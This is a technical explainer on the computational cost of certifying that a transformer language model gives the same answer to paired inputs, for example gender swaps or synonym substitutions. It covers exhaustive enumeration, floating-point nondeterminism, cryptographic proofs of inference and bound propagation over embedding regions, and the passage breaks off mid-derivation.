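# The computational cost of proving that a transformer language model answers paired inputs alike

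## The property to be proved and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text cut into short fragments and computes a score for every possible label or next fragment. People who rely on such a model often want its answer not to depend on some detail of the text. A triage recommendation should not change because the patient's record has "she" in place of "he", and a content filter should not change its decision because someone wrote "large" instead of "big". Researchers usually test for this by running the model on a number of paired inputs and counting how often the two answers differ. A proof has to cover every pair in a stated collection, including pairs that nobody has run. Depending on the collection, a proof can require anything from two runs of the model to more computation than anyone can perform.

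Both kinds of edit change answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 clinical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer on 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the answer changed on 14.1%. They note that without the paraphrase figure, one would have blamed gender for what may be general sensitivity to wording. Because about one pair in seven gets different answers, no amount of computation could prove that the model answers all such pairs alike.

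To state the property exactly, write $\mathrm{answer}(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of all pairs $(x,x')$ that differ only in a permitted way. The model has *two-run invariance* with respect to $R$ if

$$\text{for all } (x,x')\in R:\quad \mathrm{answer}(x)=\mathrm{answer}(x').$$

The inputs or pairs that the property covers form the *perturbation set*. A template is a convenient way to build one. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) combine the content $C$ of a request with a template $T$ and two values $a$ and $a'$ of a demographic attribute. The resulting prompts, $x=T(C,a)$ and $x'=T(C,a')$, differ only in the words that express the attribute. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) require the scores of any text $x$ and any copy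 $x'$ with its identity words swapped to differ by at most a tolerance $\epsilon$. Two-run invariance compares answers instead of scores, so the scores may differ by any amount as long as the answer is the same.

Choosing $R$ requires judging which pairs of inputs should get the same answer, and a valid proof does not show that this judgment was right. Garg and colleagues studied classifiers of toxic comments, and a baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. That pair belongs in $R$. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" arguably do not, because only the first is a common insult.

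The definition also requires answers that can be compared. For open-ended replies, Demir and colleagues require only that the same conclusions, assumptions and tone be roughly equally probable under both prompts, and they concede that no general formula extracts these from a text. In what follows, the answer is a class label or the top-scoring next token, and the model is deterministic, meaning that the input alone determines the output. Deployed systems are nearly, but not fully, deterministic. Earlier work had found that models set to always pick the top-scoring token do not always reproduce their answers, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, ran 500 identical cases through Gemini-3-Flash twice to measure this variation. A proof about the model as a fixed mathematical function does not cover variation introduced by the server that runs it.

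### Anchored and open pairs

A property is *anchored* if it compares the model's answers on changed prompts with its answer on one fixed prompt. For example, the fixed prompt might contain "he" where the changed prompt contains "she". One run on the fixed prompt gives the target answer, and the proof must show that every changed prompt, whether there is one or a great many, gets that same answer. In the literature on image and text classifiers, the common anchored property is local robustness, which requires every input $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of a fixed input $x$ to get the same class as $x$.

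An *open-pair* property covers every prompt in a family, such as every clinical note that fits a certain template, each paired with a copy in which the attribute is swapped. Both inputs vary together, and no answer is known beforehand. The answer may differ from one note to the next and only has to match within each pair. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) gives the version called global fairness, in which two inputs that differ in the sensitive attribute and nearly agree on all others must be assigned the same class.

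The example used throughout is a prompt of 200 tokens (the fragments into which the model cuts its text) given to a model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt mentions one attribute of the user, which has two possible values. Ten of the prompt's words have five interchangeable wordings each, including the original; a harder version has twenty such words. Each wording is one token long, so the prompt's length stays the same. For each value of the attribute, there are just under ten million combinations of wordings with ten words and about 95 trillion with twenty.

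Two different properties fit this example. The anchored property requires every combination, with either value of the attribute, to get the same answer as the original prompt. The open-pair property requires only that each combination get the same answer with "he" as with "she". Suppose that replacing "chest pain" with "chest discomfort" changes the recommendation, but in the same way for men and women. The anchored property then fails, but the open-pair property can still hold. If the anchored property holds, so does the open-pair property, because every prompt gets the original answer. The anchored property is therefore the stronger claim here, but it is often easier to prove because a method can target a single known answer.

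An open-pair property can be too strong to hold on continuous inputs. Points on either side of the border between two classes can be arbitrarily close together yet get different answers, so any classifier that uses both classes violates a requirement that all close neighbours agree. Athavale and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring agreement only where the network's confidence in one of the two answers exceeds a threshold. Lists of words do not have the problem, since two distinct prompts are never arbitrarily close, but it returns when a method replaces the list with a continuous region.

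### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run from text to scores. The concrete sizes used here come from the 8-billion-parameter model in *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on a family of small models. It has 34 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. The similarly sized model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own family, has 32 layers and also uses 4,096 numbers per token, so choosing it instead would make little difference.

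The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its *embedding*. The 200-token prompt becomes a table of 200 rows and 4,096 columns, and replacing a word with a synonym replaces one row.

Each layer then does two things, and attention comes first. At every position the model multiplies the current vector by learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by a constant, is the *attention score* $s_{ij}$, and it governs how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output at position $i$ is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced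 the transformer, write this as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. For a single position it reads

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}},\qquad \mathrm{out}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The model does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and another matrix combines the results. Ministral 3 8B has 32 query heads, which share 8 sets of keys and values.

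In a model that predicts the next token, position $i$ can use information only from itself and earlier positions, because a mask sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Everything the model computes at positions before the first changed word is therefore identical in both runs, so a proof only has to cover the positions from that word onward. If the first changed word is at position 150 of 200, only the last 51 positions can differ.

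Even with the mask, 200 positions give 20,100 pairs of query and key. Over 32 heads and 34 layers, that comes to nearly 22 million attention scores, each a sum of 128 products if the query has the usual length of 4,096 divided by 32. A graphics processor computes these scores in a fraction of a second, but enclosing every one of them in a range of possible values is harder.

After attention the model adds the result to the vector that went in, a step known as the *residual sum*. A change in one embedding therefore travels upward by two routes, through the attention computation and straight past it. The model also rescales its vectors to keep their size in check. Vaswani and colleagues used *layer normalization* for this, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their spread. Many current models, Ministral 3 among them, use a simpler variant, RMSNorm. It leaves out the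 subtraction of the mean, as *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) explains, and divides each entry by the root mean square $r(x)$ of the whole vector:

$$x_i\;\mapsto\;\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\Big(\epsilon+\frac{x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2}{d}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, the $\gamma_i$ are learned factors, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every entry of the output depends on every entry of the input, because the denominator is computed from all the input entries.

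The other half of a layer is the *feed-forward* part, which treats each position separately. In the original design it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies by another matrix. Ministral 3 uses a gated form, SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x)=\big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{down}},$$

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the $W$s are learned matrices. The inner vectors have 14,336 entries. ReLU bends one number at a time. The gate multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, and so resembles attention more than it resembles the older feed-forward layer.

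After the last layer a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into *logits*, one score $z_j$ per candidate answer. A classifier may have two of these. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and so produces as many logits for each next token. The answer $y$ is the candidate with the largest logit, and the quantity that most proofs work on is its *margin*, its lead over the strongest rival:

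$$m_y(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}z_j(x).$$

The answer stays the same as long as the margin is positive. A model can also apply a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities, but this preserves their order, so a proof about the top answer can omit the softmax.

### What counts as a proof

With the margin in hand, an anchored property becomes a statement about one number. Let $y$ be the answer to the fixed prompt and $S$ the set of changed prompts. The property holds exactly when the smallest margin over the whole set,

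$$\delta=\min_{x'\in S} m_y(x'),$$

is positive. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, the first method for verifying transformers, do not try to compute $\delta$ itself, because the exact minimum is too hard to find. They compute a lower bound $\delta^{L}\le\delta$. If $\delta^{L}$ is positive then so is $\delta$, and the property holds for every member of $S$. A proof of this kind is a *certificate*. A million test pairs without a single change of answer do not amount to one, unless those million pairs are the whole perturbation set.

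A method is *sound* if it never certifies a property that fails. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always produces either a certificate or a pair of inputs on which the answers differ. Running the model on every member of a finite set is both sound and complete. Most methods that scale to transformers are sound but not complete, because they compute their lower bound over a *relaxation*, a larger and simpler set that encloses all the outputs the model can produce. Whatever holds throughout the relaxation also holds for the real outputs. But the relaxation also contains outputs that no input produces, and some of those may have a negative margin.

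Suppose the true smallest margin is 0.4 and the method reports a lower bound of −0.3. The property holds, but the method cannot prove it. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call such a case a false alarm and attribute it to the error that accumulates when each nonlinear step is approximated separately. "Not certified" therefore means only that the method did not prove the property in the time it had. Only a counterexample shows that the model fails. If a method certifies 60% of a test set, the other 40% is a mixture of real failures and inputs for which a tighter bound might have proved the property.

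Some certificates require almost no computation. Garg and colleagues describe *blindness*, which replaces every identity word with the same placeholder before the text reaches the classifier. Two inputs that differed only in that word become identical, so their answers must agree, and proving this requires no analysis of the network. However, the model can no longer distinguish identities where it should, and the method does not cover swaps that change several words, such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Proofs require much more computation when the model must still take the attribute as input.

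### Where the cost comes from

The *number of inputs* is the reason the proof requires so much computation. In a transformer, the effect of one synonym can depend on the other nine words, so without further argument each of the ten million combinations in the running example has to be checked separately. If the margin were a linear function of the embeddings, each of the ten words would contribute its own term, and the worst combination would consist of the worst wording of each word. Fifty small calculations would then replace ten million runs.

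The *nonlinear operations* make the proof difficult, and they add computation when a method bounds many inputs together. Shi and colleagues sort the operations of a transformer by difficulty. Bounds pass easily through linear maps. Functions of one number, such as ReLU or the exponential, have to be enclosed between two straight lines. Attention is the hardest, because it multiplies and divides quantities that all vary with the input (query by key, weight by value, exponential by sum) and because the output at each position depends on many other positions. Each enclosure is a little too wide, and the next layer starts from the widened range.

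An anchored property mostly avoids the need to analyze a second run, since the answer on the fixed side is already known. An open-pair property has no fixed side, so the proof must cover both runs. Verification researchers call this a 2-safety property, meaning that only a pair of runs can violate it. The standard approach, self-composition, joins two copies of the network into one larger network. This doubles the number of operations to bound, and the method must also track how closely the values in the two copies move together.

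## Running the model on every input in the set

The most direct way to certify that the model answers alike is to run it on every input in the perturbation set and compare the answers. The method is sound and complete, so the only obstacle is the number of runs.

### Counting the inputs

Suppose that position $i$ of a prompt accepts $m_i$ interchangeable words, counting the original. The choices are independent, so the number of prompts is the product of the list lengths:

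$$N=\prod_i m_i .$$

For the running example, this gives $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ prompts with ten words and $5^{20}\approx 9.5\times 10^{13}$ with twenty.

Edits that do not come from a short list produce much larger sets. If up to $k$ of a prompt's $n$ tokens may change into any other token from a vocabulary of size $V$, there are $\binom{n}{j}$ ways to pick $j$ positions and $V-1$ replacements at each, so

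$$N=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}(V-1)^j .$$

For a 200-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, about the size of Llama 3's, replacing any one token allows about 26 million prompts, and replacing any two allows about $3.3\times 10^{14}$. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^L$ strings of length $L$. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives a count of about $10^{90}$. Reordering $n$ items, such as the symptoms in a patient's record, gives $n!$ prompts, which is 3.6 million for ten symptoms and 1.3 trillion for fifteen.

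Checking that a model gives the same answer to all $N$ inputs takes $N$ runs and $N-1$ comparisons, because if every answer equals the first one, all the answers equal each other. The 9.8 million prompts above form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, or about 48 trillion, but checking that they all get the same answer would take only 9.8 million runs. $N$ runs are also enough when the property sets a tolerance on scores, as it does in Garg and colleagues' work, because the largest difference between any two scores is the maximum minus the minimum.

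Checking a swap over a family $C$ of contexts takes two runs and one comparison per context, or $2|C|$ runs in total. In the running example, $C$ contains the 9.8 million combinations of wordings, so checking the open-pair property takes 19.5 million runs. The anchored property concerns the same 19.5 million prompts, so one table of answers is enough to check both properties, and the anchored property loses the advantage it has with other methods.

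### The budget

A forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP), a multiplication and an addition, per parameter per token. For 8 billion parameters and 200 tokens, that comes to

$$2\times 8\times 10^{9}\times 200=3.2\times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Attention scores and weighted averages add less than one percent at this length. Assuming one accelerator (a graphics processor or similar chip) sustains $4\times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second, a run takes 8 milliseconds. The table applies that time to the sets counted above. Every row except the first keeps the user's attribute fixed, so covering both values doubles the time in those rows.

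| What may change | Inputs | Time on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute, in one fixed prompt | 2 | 16 milliseconds |
| The order of ten items | 3.6 million | 8 hours |
| Ten words, five wordings each | 9.8 million | 22 hours |
| Any one token | 26 million | 2.4 days |
| The order of fifteen items | 1.3 × 10¹² | 330 years |
| Twenty words, five wordings each | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 24,000 years |
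| Any two tokens | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83,000 years |
| Twenty free tokens, vocabulary of 32,000 | 10⁹⁰ | about 10⁸⁰ years |

Chen and colleagues reject brute force over synonyms because it quickly becomes infeasible, particularly for long sentences and words with many synonyms. They are right about twenty words, but checking ten takes less than two days, even with both values of the attribute. Researchers have run exhaustive checks of this kind on real language models.

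These times cover a single pass over the prompt, which is all that a class label or one next token requires. Generating a longer reply takes more time per token than reading the prompt. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), reading a prompt often achieves three to five times the throughput of generating text token by token, because the accelerator can process many prompt tokens in parallel.

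Prompts in the set also share most of their text. Thanks to the mask, a program can compute everything before the first changed word once, store the keys and values, and branch into five continuations at that word. It branches again at the next one. If the ten words stand 20 tokens apart, the average cost per combination is

$$20\left(1+\tfrac15+\tfrac1{25}+\dots\right)\approx 25\ \text{tokens}$$

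instead of 200. The 22 hours shrink to under three. With twenty words spaced 10 tokens apart, the cost is 12.5 tokens per combination, and the 24,000 years become about 1,500. A company that could spare 3,000 accelerators for a year could then enumerate both values of the attribute.

Five more words would multiply the computation by $5^5 = 3{,}125$. Each combination needs at least one new token of computation, so reuse can save at most a factor of 200 on this prompt, enough to offset three extra words ($5^3 = 125$) but not four ($5^4 = 625$). Batching, which means running many prompts at once so that the chip loads the weights only once for all of them, is mostly needed to reach the assumed speed, especially when each continuation is only a few tokens long. Reuse, batching and additional hardware each divide the running time by some factor, but the number of combinations grows exponentially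 with the number of words.

A property that fails on many contexts takes much less computation to disprove. If one context in seven gives different answers, as in the exam questions of Yang and colleagues, checking contexts in random order finds a counterexample after about seven. Checking every context is necessary only if the property holds or very nearly holds.

### What a verifier can do without the weights

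Choosing inputs more cleverly does not help a black-box verifier, which has access only to inputs and outputs. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that if a set $D$ contains every string up to some length, any sound black-box verifier needs $\Omega(|D|)$ queries in the worst case, so the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the size of the set.

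Suppose the verifier certifies a model without having tried some input $x^{*}$ from a finite list. A second model could differ from the first only in its answer at $x^{*}$. The verifier would receive the same replies from both models and certify both, and the second certificate would be false. For a swap over contexts, leaving out either member of any pair would allow the same error, so the verifier has to make all $2|C|$ queries.

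Choosing inputs at random barely changes this. A verifier that tries 90% of the set misses a single exception one time in ten, and in general it must try at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the set, on average, to keep its chance of a false certificate below $\delta$. (Much smaller samples can support claims about *most* of the set.)

One might object that a trained transformer is not an arbitrary function and may be unable to make an exception for one input in 95 trillion. It can, and one unit is enough. Let attention gather twenty numbers $b_1,\dots,b_{20}$ at the last position, where $b_i$ is 1 if word $i$ has one particular wording and 0 otherwise. Then

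$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1+\dots+b_{20}-19)$$

equals 1 for exactly one combination and 0 for all the others, and a later layer can turn that 1 into a different answer. So knowing the architecture does not help a verifier that lacks the weights.

Someone who can read the weights might find that unit. The lower bound no longer applies, because the two models that looked identical from outside have different weights. More usefully, the weights allow reasoning about many inputs together. The problem can be solved exactly and efficiently for a single attention head, but this does not guarantee a shortcut for a full model.

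Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification becomes tractable only when the set has a compact symbolic description, for example as a regular language, a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize. Lists of synonyms meet that condition. They propose approximating a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with numbers attached to its transitions. To build it, they fill a table with the model's output on every string made by joining two strings of up to $\theta$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and $\theta=10$, the table has about $10^{90}$ entries. A compact description therefore helps only if the method using it avoids listing the inputs.

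### Rounding, batches and real numbers

Running the model on every input certifies the outputs as the machine computed them. Computers round after each operation, so the order of addition can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Adding the two small numbers together and then adding 1.0 gives about 1.0078, but adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0. Each is too small to round the sum up to the next number that the format can represent.

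A transformer sums thousands of products at every step, and the software chooses the order of addition based partly on the shapes of the matrices, which depend on how many requests the server is processing together. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines identifies varying batch size as the main reason hosted models give varying answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 80 different texts, even though the model always picked the most likely token.

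The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave both about 46.6%, with "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so rounding changed that difference by about 0.125. Adjacent BF16 values between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart.

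They also ran each of four models in twelve set-ups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of graphics processors. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is close in size to the model in the running example, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups on a set of competition mathematics problems was 1.92 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Those replies were long, and one changed token can alter everything after it. A one-token answer can change in only one place, but an enumeration covers millions of prompts, and some of them may have margins close to zero.

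Much of this variation is reproducible. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got bit-identical results from repeated runs with the same processor model, software versions, number format, division of work among processors and batch size. The exceptions were some models with integer-compressed weights, which he traced to routines where parallel threads add to one total in whatever order they finish. The number of other requests in a batch affected the result, but their text never did. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected the stage in which the model processed the prompt, but the prompt in the running example is far shorter.

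The certificate from an enumeration therefore holds for one recorded set-up. A live service might process the "he" prompt in a batch of four and the "she" prompt in a batch of nine, and a comparison at one fixed batch size does not cover that pair. Treating batch size as part of the input solves this, but requires 64 times as many runs for batches of up to 64. Alternatively, the service can use routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one such set of routines and DeepSeek's claim of minimal overhead for another. Sharing prefixes can also change the order of addition, because a short continuation produces matrices of a different shape from those of a whole prompt. An enumeration that shares prefixes matches the live service only if the service computes its answers in the same way.

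By contrast, proofs by bounds usually describe an ideal function that no machine computes exactly. Chen and colleagues, for example, define their property for a function on vectors of real numbers, for which $(a+b)+c$ always equals $a+(b+c)$, so their certificate does not depend on batch size or hardware.

If rounding never moves any logit by more than $\eta$, the computed and exact margins differ by at most $2\eta$. A real-number proof with a lower bound $\delta^{L}>2\eta$ on the margin therefore also holds for the machine, and an enumeration in which every computed margin exceeds $2\eta$ also holds for the ideal function. Finding a rigorous $\eta$ is hard, because it must account for the rounding in every operation of all 34 layers, and measured differences between machines only suggest its size. Recording the smallest margin along with the answers is still useful, because it helps identify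 the prompts whose answers are most likely to change on other hardware.

### Checking someone else's enumeration

A hospital or a regulator may have to rely on runs that the model's owner carried out. Anyone can generate the list of prompts from the word lists, so only the answers need checking. A third party with access to the weights can check them by repeating the runs, which takes as much computation as the original enumeration. The third party does not need the same hardware as the owner. Cankaya built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the results of several Nvidia chips bit for bit, and tested it on a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model.

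Rerunning a random sample of the inputs takes less computation than rerunning them all, and works well for catching systematic cheating. Karvonen and colleagues replay a provider's output on a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, and over 98% of tokens match exactly. Within 300 tokens, they can distinguish almost perfectly between the advertised model and a copy compressed to 4 bits. A certificate of invariance requires more than a sample, because one false entry in the table can hide the only counterexample, and rechecking a random 1% of the runs has only a 1% chance of finding that entry.

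Cryptographic proofs of inference let a third party check every run without seeing the weights. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Such proofs used to be slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needed 803 seconds to prove each forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation.

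Anthropic's FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100 processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The model has 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any token. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the processor time of ordinary serving. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, or 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model.

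Overheads of 41 to 94 times would increase the time for the running example's 19.5 million runs from 43 hours to roughly two and a half to five and a half months on one accelerator. This estimate is rough because the two systems measure overhead against different baselines and FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token.

A FlashProve proof for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, whereas an accelerator at the speed assumed above could recompute the request in about a tenth of a second. Someone who has the weights and an accelerator could therefore check the results faster by repeating the runs. Sable does not hide the weights well enough for a closed model, because Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would suffice to recover all of them, and an enumeration with one proof per run would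 publish a thousand times as many.

Both systems prove an integer version of the model. Integer sums are exact in any order, which removes the rounding problem, but the integer version is a different function from the original. On a standard text collection, the top token of Sable's integer model matched that of the BF16 model at 86.3% of positions. Solberg also cites results for FlashProve, which disagreed with a 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another. The proved enumeration certifies the integer model, so the owner would have to deploy that model for the certificate to apply.

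*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises the same objection and proposes proving the floating-point computation itself. After each reply, the system checks randomly chosen blocks of the calculation and accepts small rounding differences. The default settings would catch a provider that sends requests to a cheaper model, but they also accept a reply in which blocks making up just under half of the total compute are wrong. That tolerance is too loose for a certificate that a single wrong answer would invalidate.

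## Replacing a list of tokens by a continuous region

The layers of a transformer operate only on word embeddings. A method can therefore enclose the embeddings of the five wordings allowed at one position in a continuous region and bound the margin over every point inside it. In the running example, ten such regions, one for each variable word, contain all 9.8 million combinations, so a single computation that passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers covers them all.

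Three shapes are common:

- A *box* contains every vector whose coordinates each lie between the smallest and largest value of that coordinate among the allowed embeddings.
- A *ball* contains every vector within a chosen distance of the original word's embedding. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the ball is a cube.
- The *convex hull* contains all weighted averages of the allowed embeddings, and is the smallest convex set that includes them.

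The hull is the tightest of the three and the hardest to work with. According to *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), constructing a hull around $p$ points in $m$ dimensions takes on the order of $p^{m/2}$ operations, compared with $m$ for a box. Every verifier accepts boxes, so most work uses them.

### How much of the region is not a word

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with "big" at $(0,0)$, "large" at $(1,0)$ and "huge" at $(0,1)$. The hull is a triangle of area 0.5, the box is a unit square, and the smallest ball centered on "big" that contains both synonyms has radius 1. Now add a fourth synonym, "considerable", at $(4,3)$.

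| Shape | Area with three words | Area with the distant synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Box | 1 | 12 |
| Ball around "big" | 3.1 | 78.5 |

Only four points in each of these regions are allowed words. The rest are mostly vectors that no text produces, but a proof must show that the model gives the right answer there too. Some may be words that are not on the list. For example, if "small" lies at $(3,\,0.5)$, it is inside the box and the ball but outside the hull, so a method that uses the box can succeed only if the model also gives the same answer for "small".

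With 4,096 coordinates, the convex hull of five points has at most four dimensions, whereas the smallest axis-aligned box containing them generally extends in all 4,096 and has $2^{4096}$ corners, about $10^{1233}$. Training can shrink these regions, which is why Chen and colleagues train the embeddings of gender terms to lie close together.

### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is supposed to represent. The gap is clearest for a ball. In the example, the ball of radius 0.5 around "big" contains no other word, so certifying it proves nothing about synonyms. A ball of radius 1 still leaves out "considerable".

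Casadio and colleagues measured the gap on 3,400 questions asking whether a chatbot is a robot and 989 medical queries. A transformer turned each sentence into a single vector, and a classifier with two small layers labelled the vector. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 10,000 parameters, not the transformer. The researchers used programs to reword every sentence with typos, word edits and, for the medical queries, paraphrases. They counted how many rewordings fell inside the regions, which they call *generalisability*. The table lists generalisability alongside the share of regions that ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier, could certify for a classifier with ordinary training.

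| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Robot questions: regions certified | Medical queries: rewordings inside | Medical queries: regions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, half-width 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Cube, half-width 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Box around sample rewordings | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |

The small cubes have very high certification rates, but they contain only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings of the medical queries. Someone choosing a region by certification rate alone would pick the least useful one.

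Boxes around actual rewordings are easier to certify because of their shape. The medical boxes have about 200 times the average volume of the wider cubes, yet ERAN certified ten times as many of them. Casadio and colleagues also make each box tighter by rotating the coordinate axes to match the directions in which the sentences vary most. In a comparison using one verifier, zonotopes (shapes built by adding line segments together) raised the certified share from 29.10% to 55.73%.

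The researchers trained the classifier on the worst points they could find inside the boxes and switched to Marabou, a stronger, complete verifier. These changes further raised the share of boxes certified, to 45.12% for robot questions and 82.24% for medical queries. The counts of rewordings probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the same kinds of edits produced both the boxes and many of the test sentences.

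A region can also contain a sentence that should get a different answer. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's vector lies inside a region certified for the original question's label, the classifier provably mislabels it.

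In the running example, the box or hull is built from an explicit list of wordings and contains all of them, so a certificate for the region proves the property for the list. The extra points in the region can only cause false alarms, in which the check fails even though the property holds for every wording on the list.

### Interval bounds over synonym sets

Two papers from 2019 brought this approach to text: Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, and Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Both use *interval bound propagation*, which gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit and computes the limits for each layer from those of the layer before. For a linear layer $Wx+b$ with inputs between $l$ and $u$, the new limits are

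$$l'=W^{+}l+W^{-}u+b,\qquad u'=W^{+}u+W^{-}l+b,$$

where $W^{+}$ and $W^{-}$ hold the positive and negative entries of $W$. ReLU is simply applied to both limits. The whole computation takes about as long as two ordinary runs.

Jia and colleagues certified robustness to word substitutions in film reviews and in the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Their models were a bag-of-words model (which ignores word order), a convolutional network, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and a small attention-based model, each with around 100,000 parameters. Huang and colleagues used convolutional networks of similar size and also allowed typing errors that replace a character with one from a neighbouring key. With one such error per text, their largest perturbation sets had 206 members for film-review sentences and 722 for news items, according to *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein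 Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025). It is easy to run even a model with 8 billion parameters on every member of sets that small.

Researchers started with small networks because intervals don't record how values depend on each other. Let $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, and let one layer compute $a=x+y$ and $b=x-y$. The intervals are $[0,2]$ for $a$ and $[-1,1]$ for $b$. If the next layer computes $a-b$, the true value is $2y$, which lies in $[0,2]$, but subtracting the intervals gives $[-1,3]$, which is twice as wide. The same loss occurs at each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao et al., 2022) reports that interval widths grow exponentially with depth and that the bounds were too loose to use on BERT, a transformer from 2018. If each layer doubled the width, the 34 layers of the model in the running example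 would multiply it by about 17 billion.

Even on shallow networks, the bounds are loose unless training takes them into account. Jia and colleagues trained their models to minimize the upper bound on the loss over all substitutions, which made the bounds much tighter. A certificate of this kind therefore usually requires a model trained for it, and does not apply to one already deployed.

### Minimizing a linear bound over the lists

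Linear bounds avoid part of this loss by carrying formulas in the inputs instead of plain ranges, so that the $x$ in $a-b$ cancels. At the end, the method has a statement of the form

$$m_y(x)\;\ge\;c+\sum_i a_i\cdot x_i ,$$

which holds for every point in the region, where $x_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ and the vectors $a_i$ and the constant $c$ come from the analysis. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, built a framework that derives such bounds automatically for general networks, much as standard software derives gradients.

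The right-hand side is a sum with one term per position, so its minimum over all combinations of words is

$$c+\sum_i \min_{w}\; a_i\cdot e_{i,w},$$

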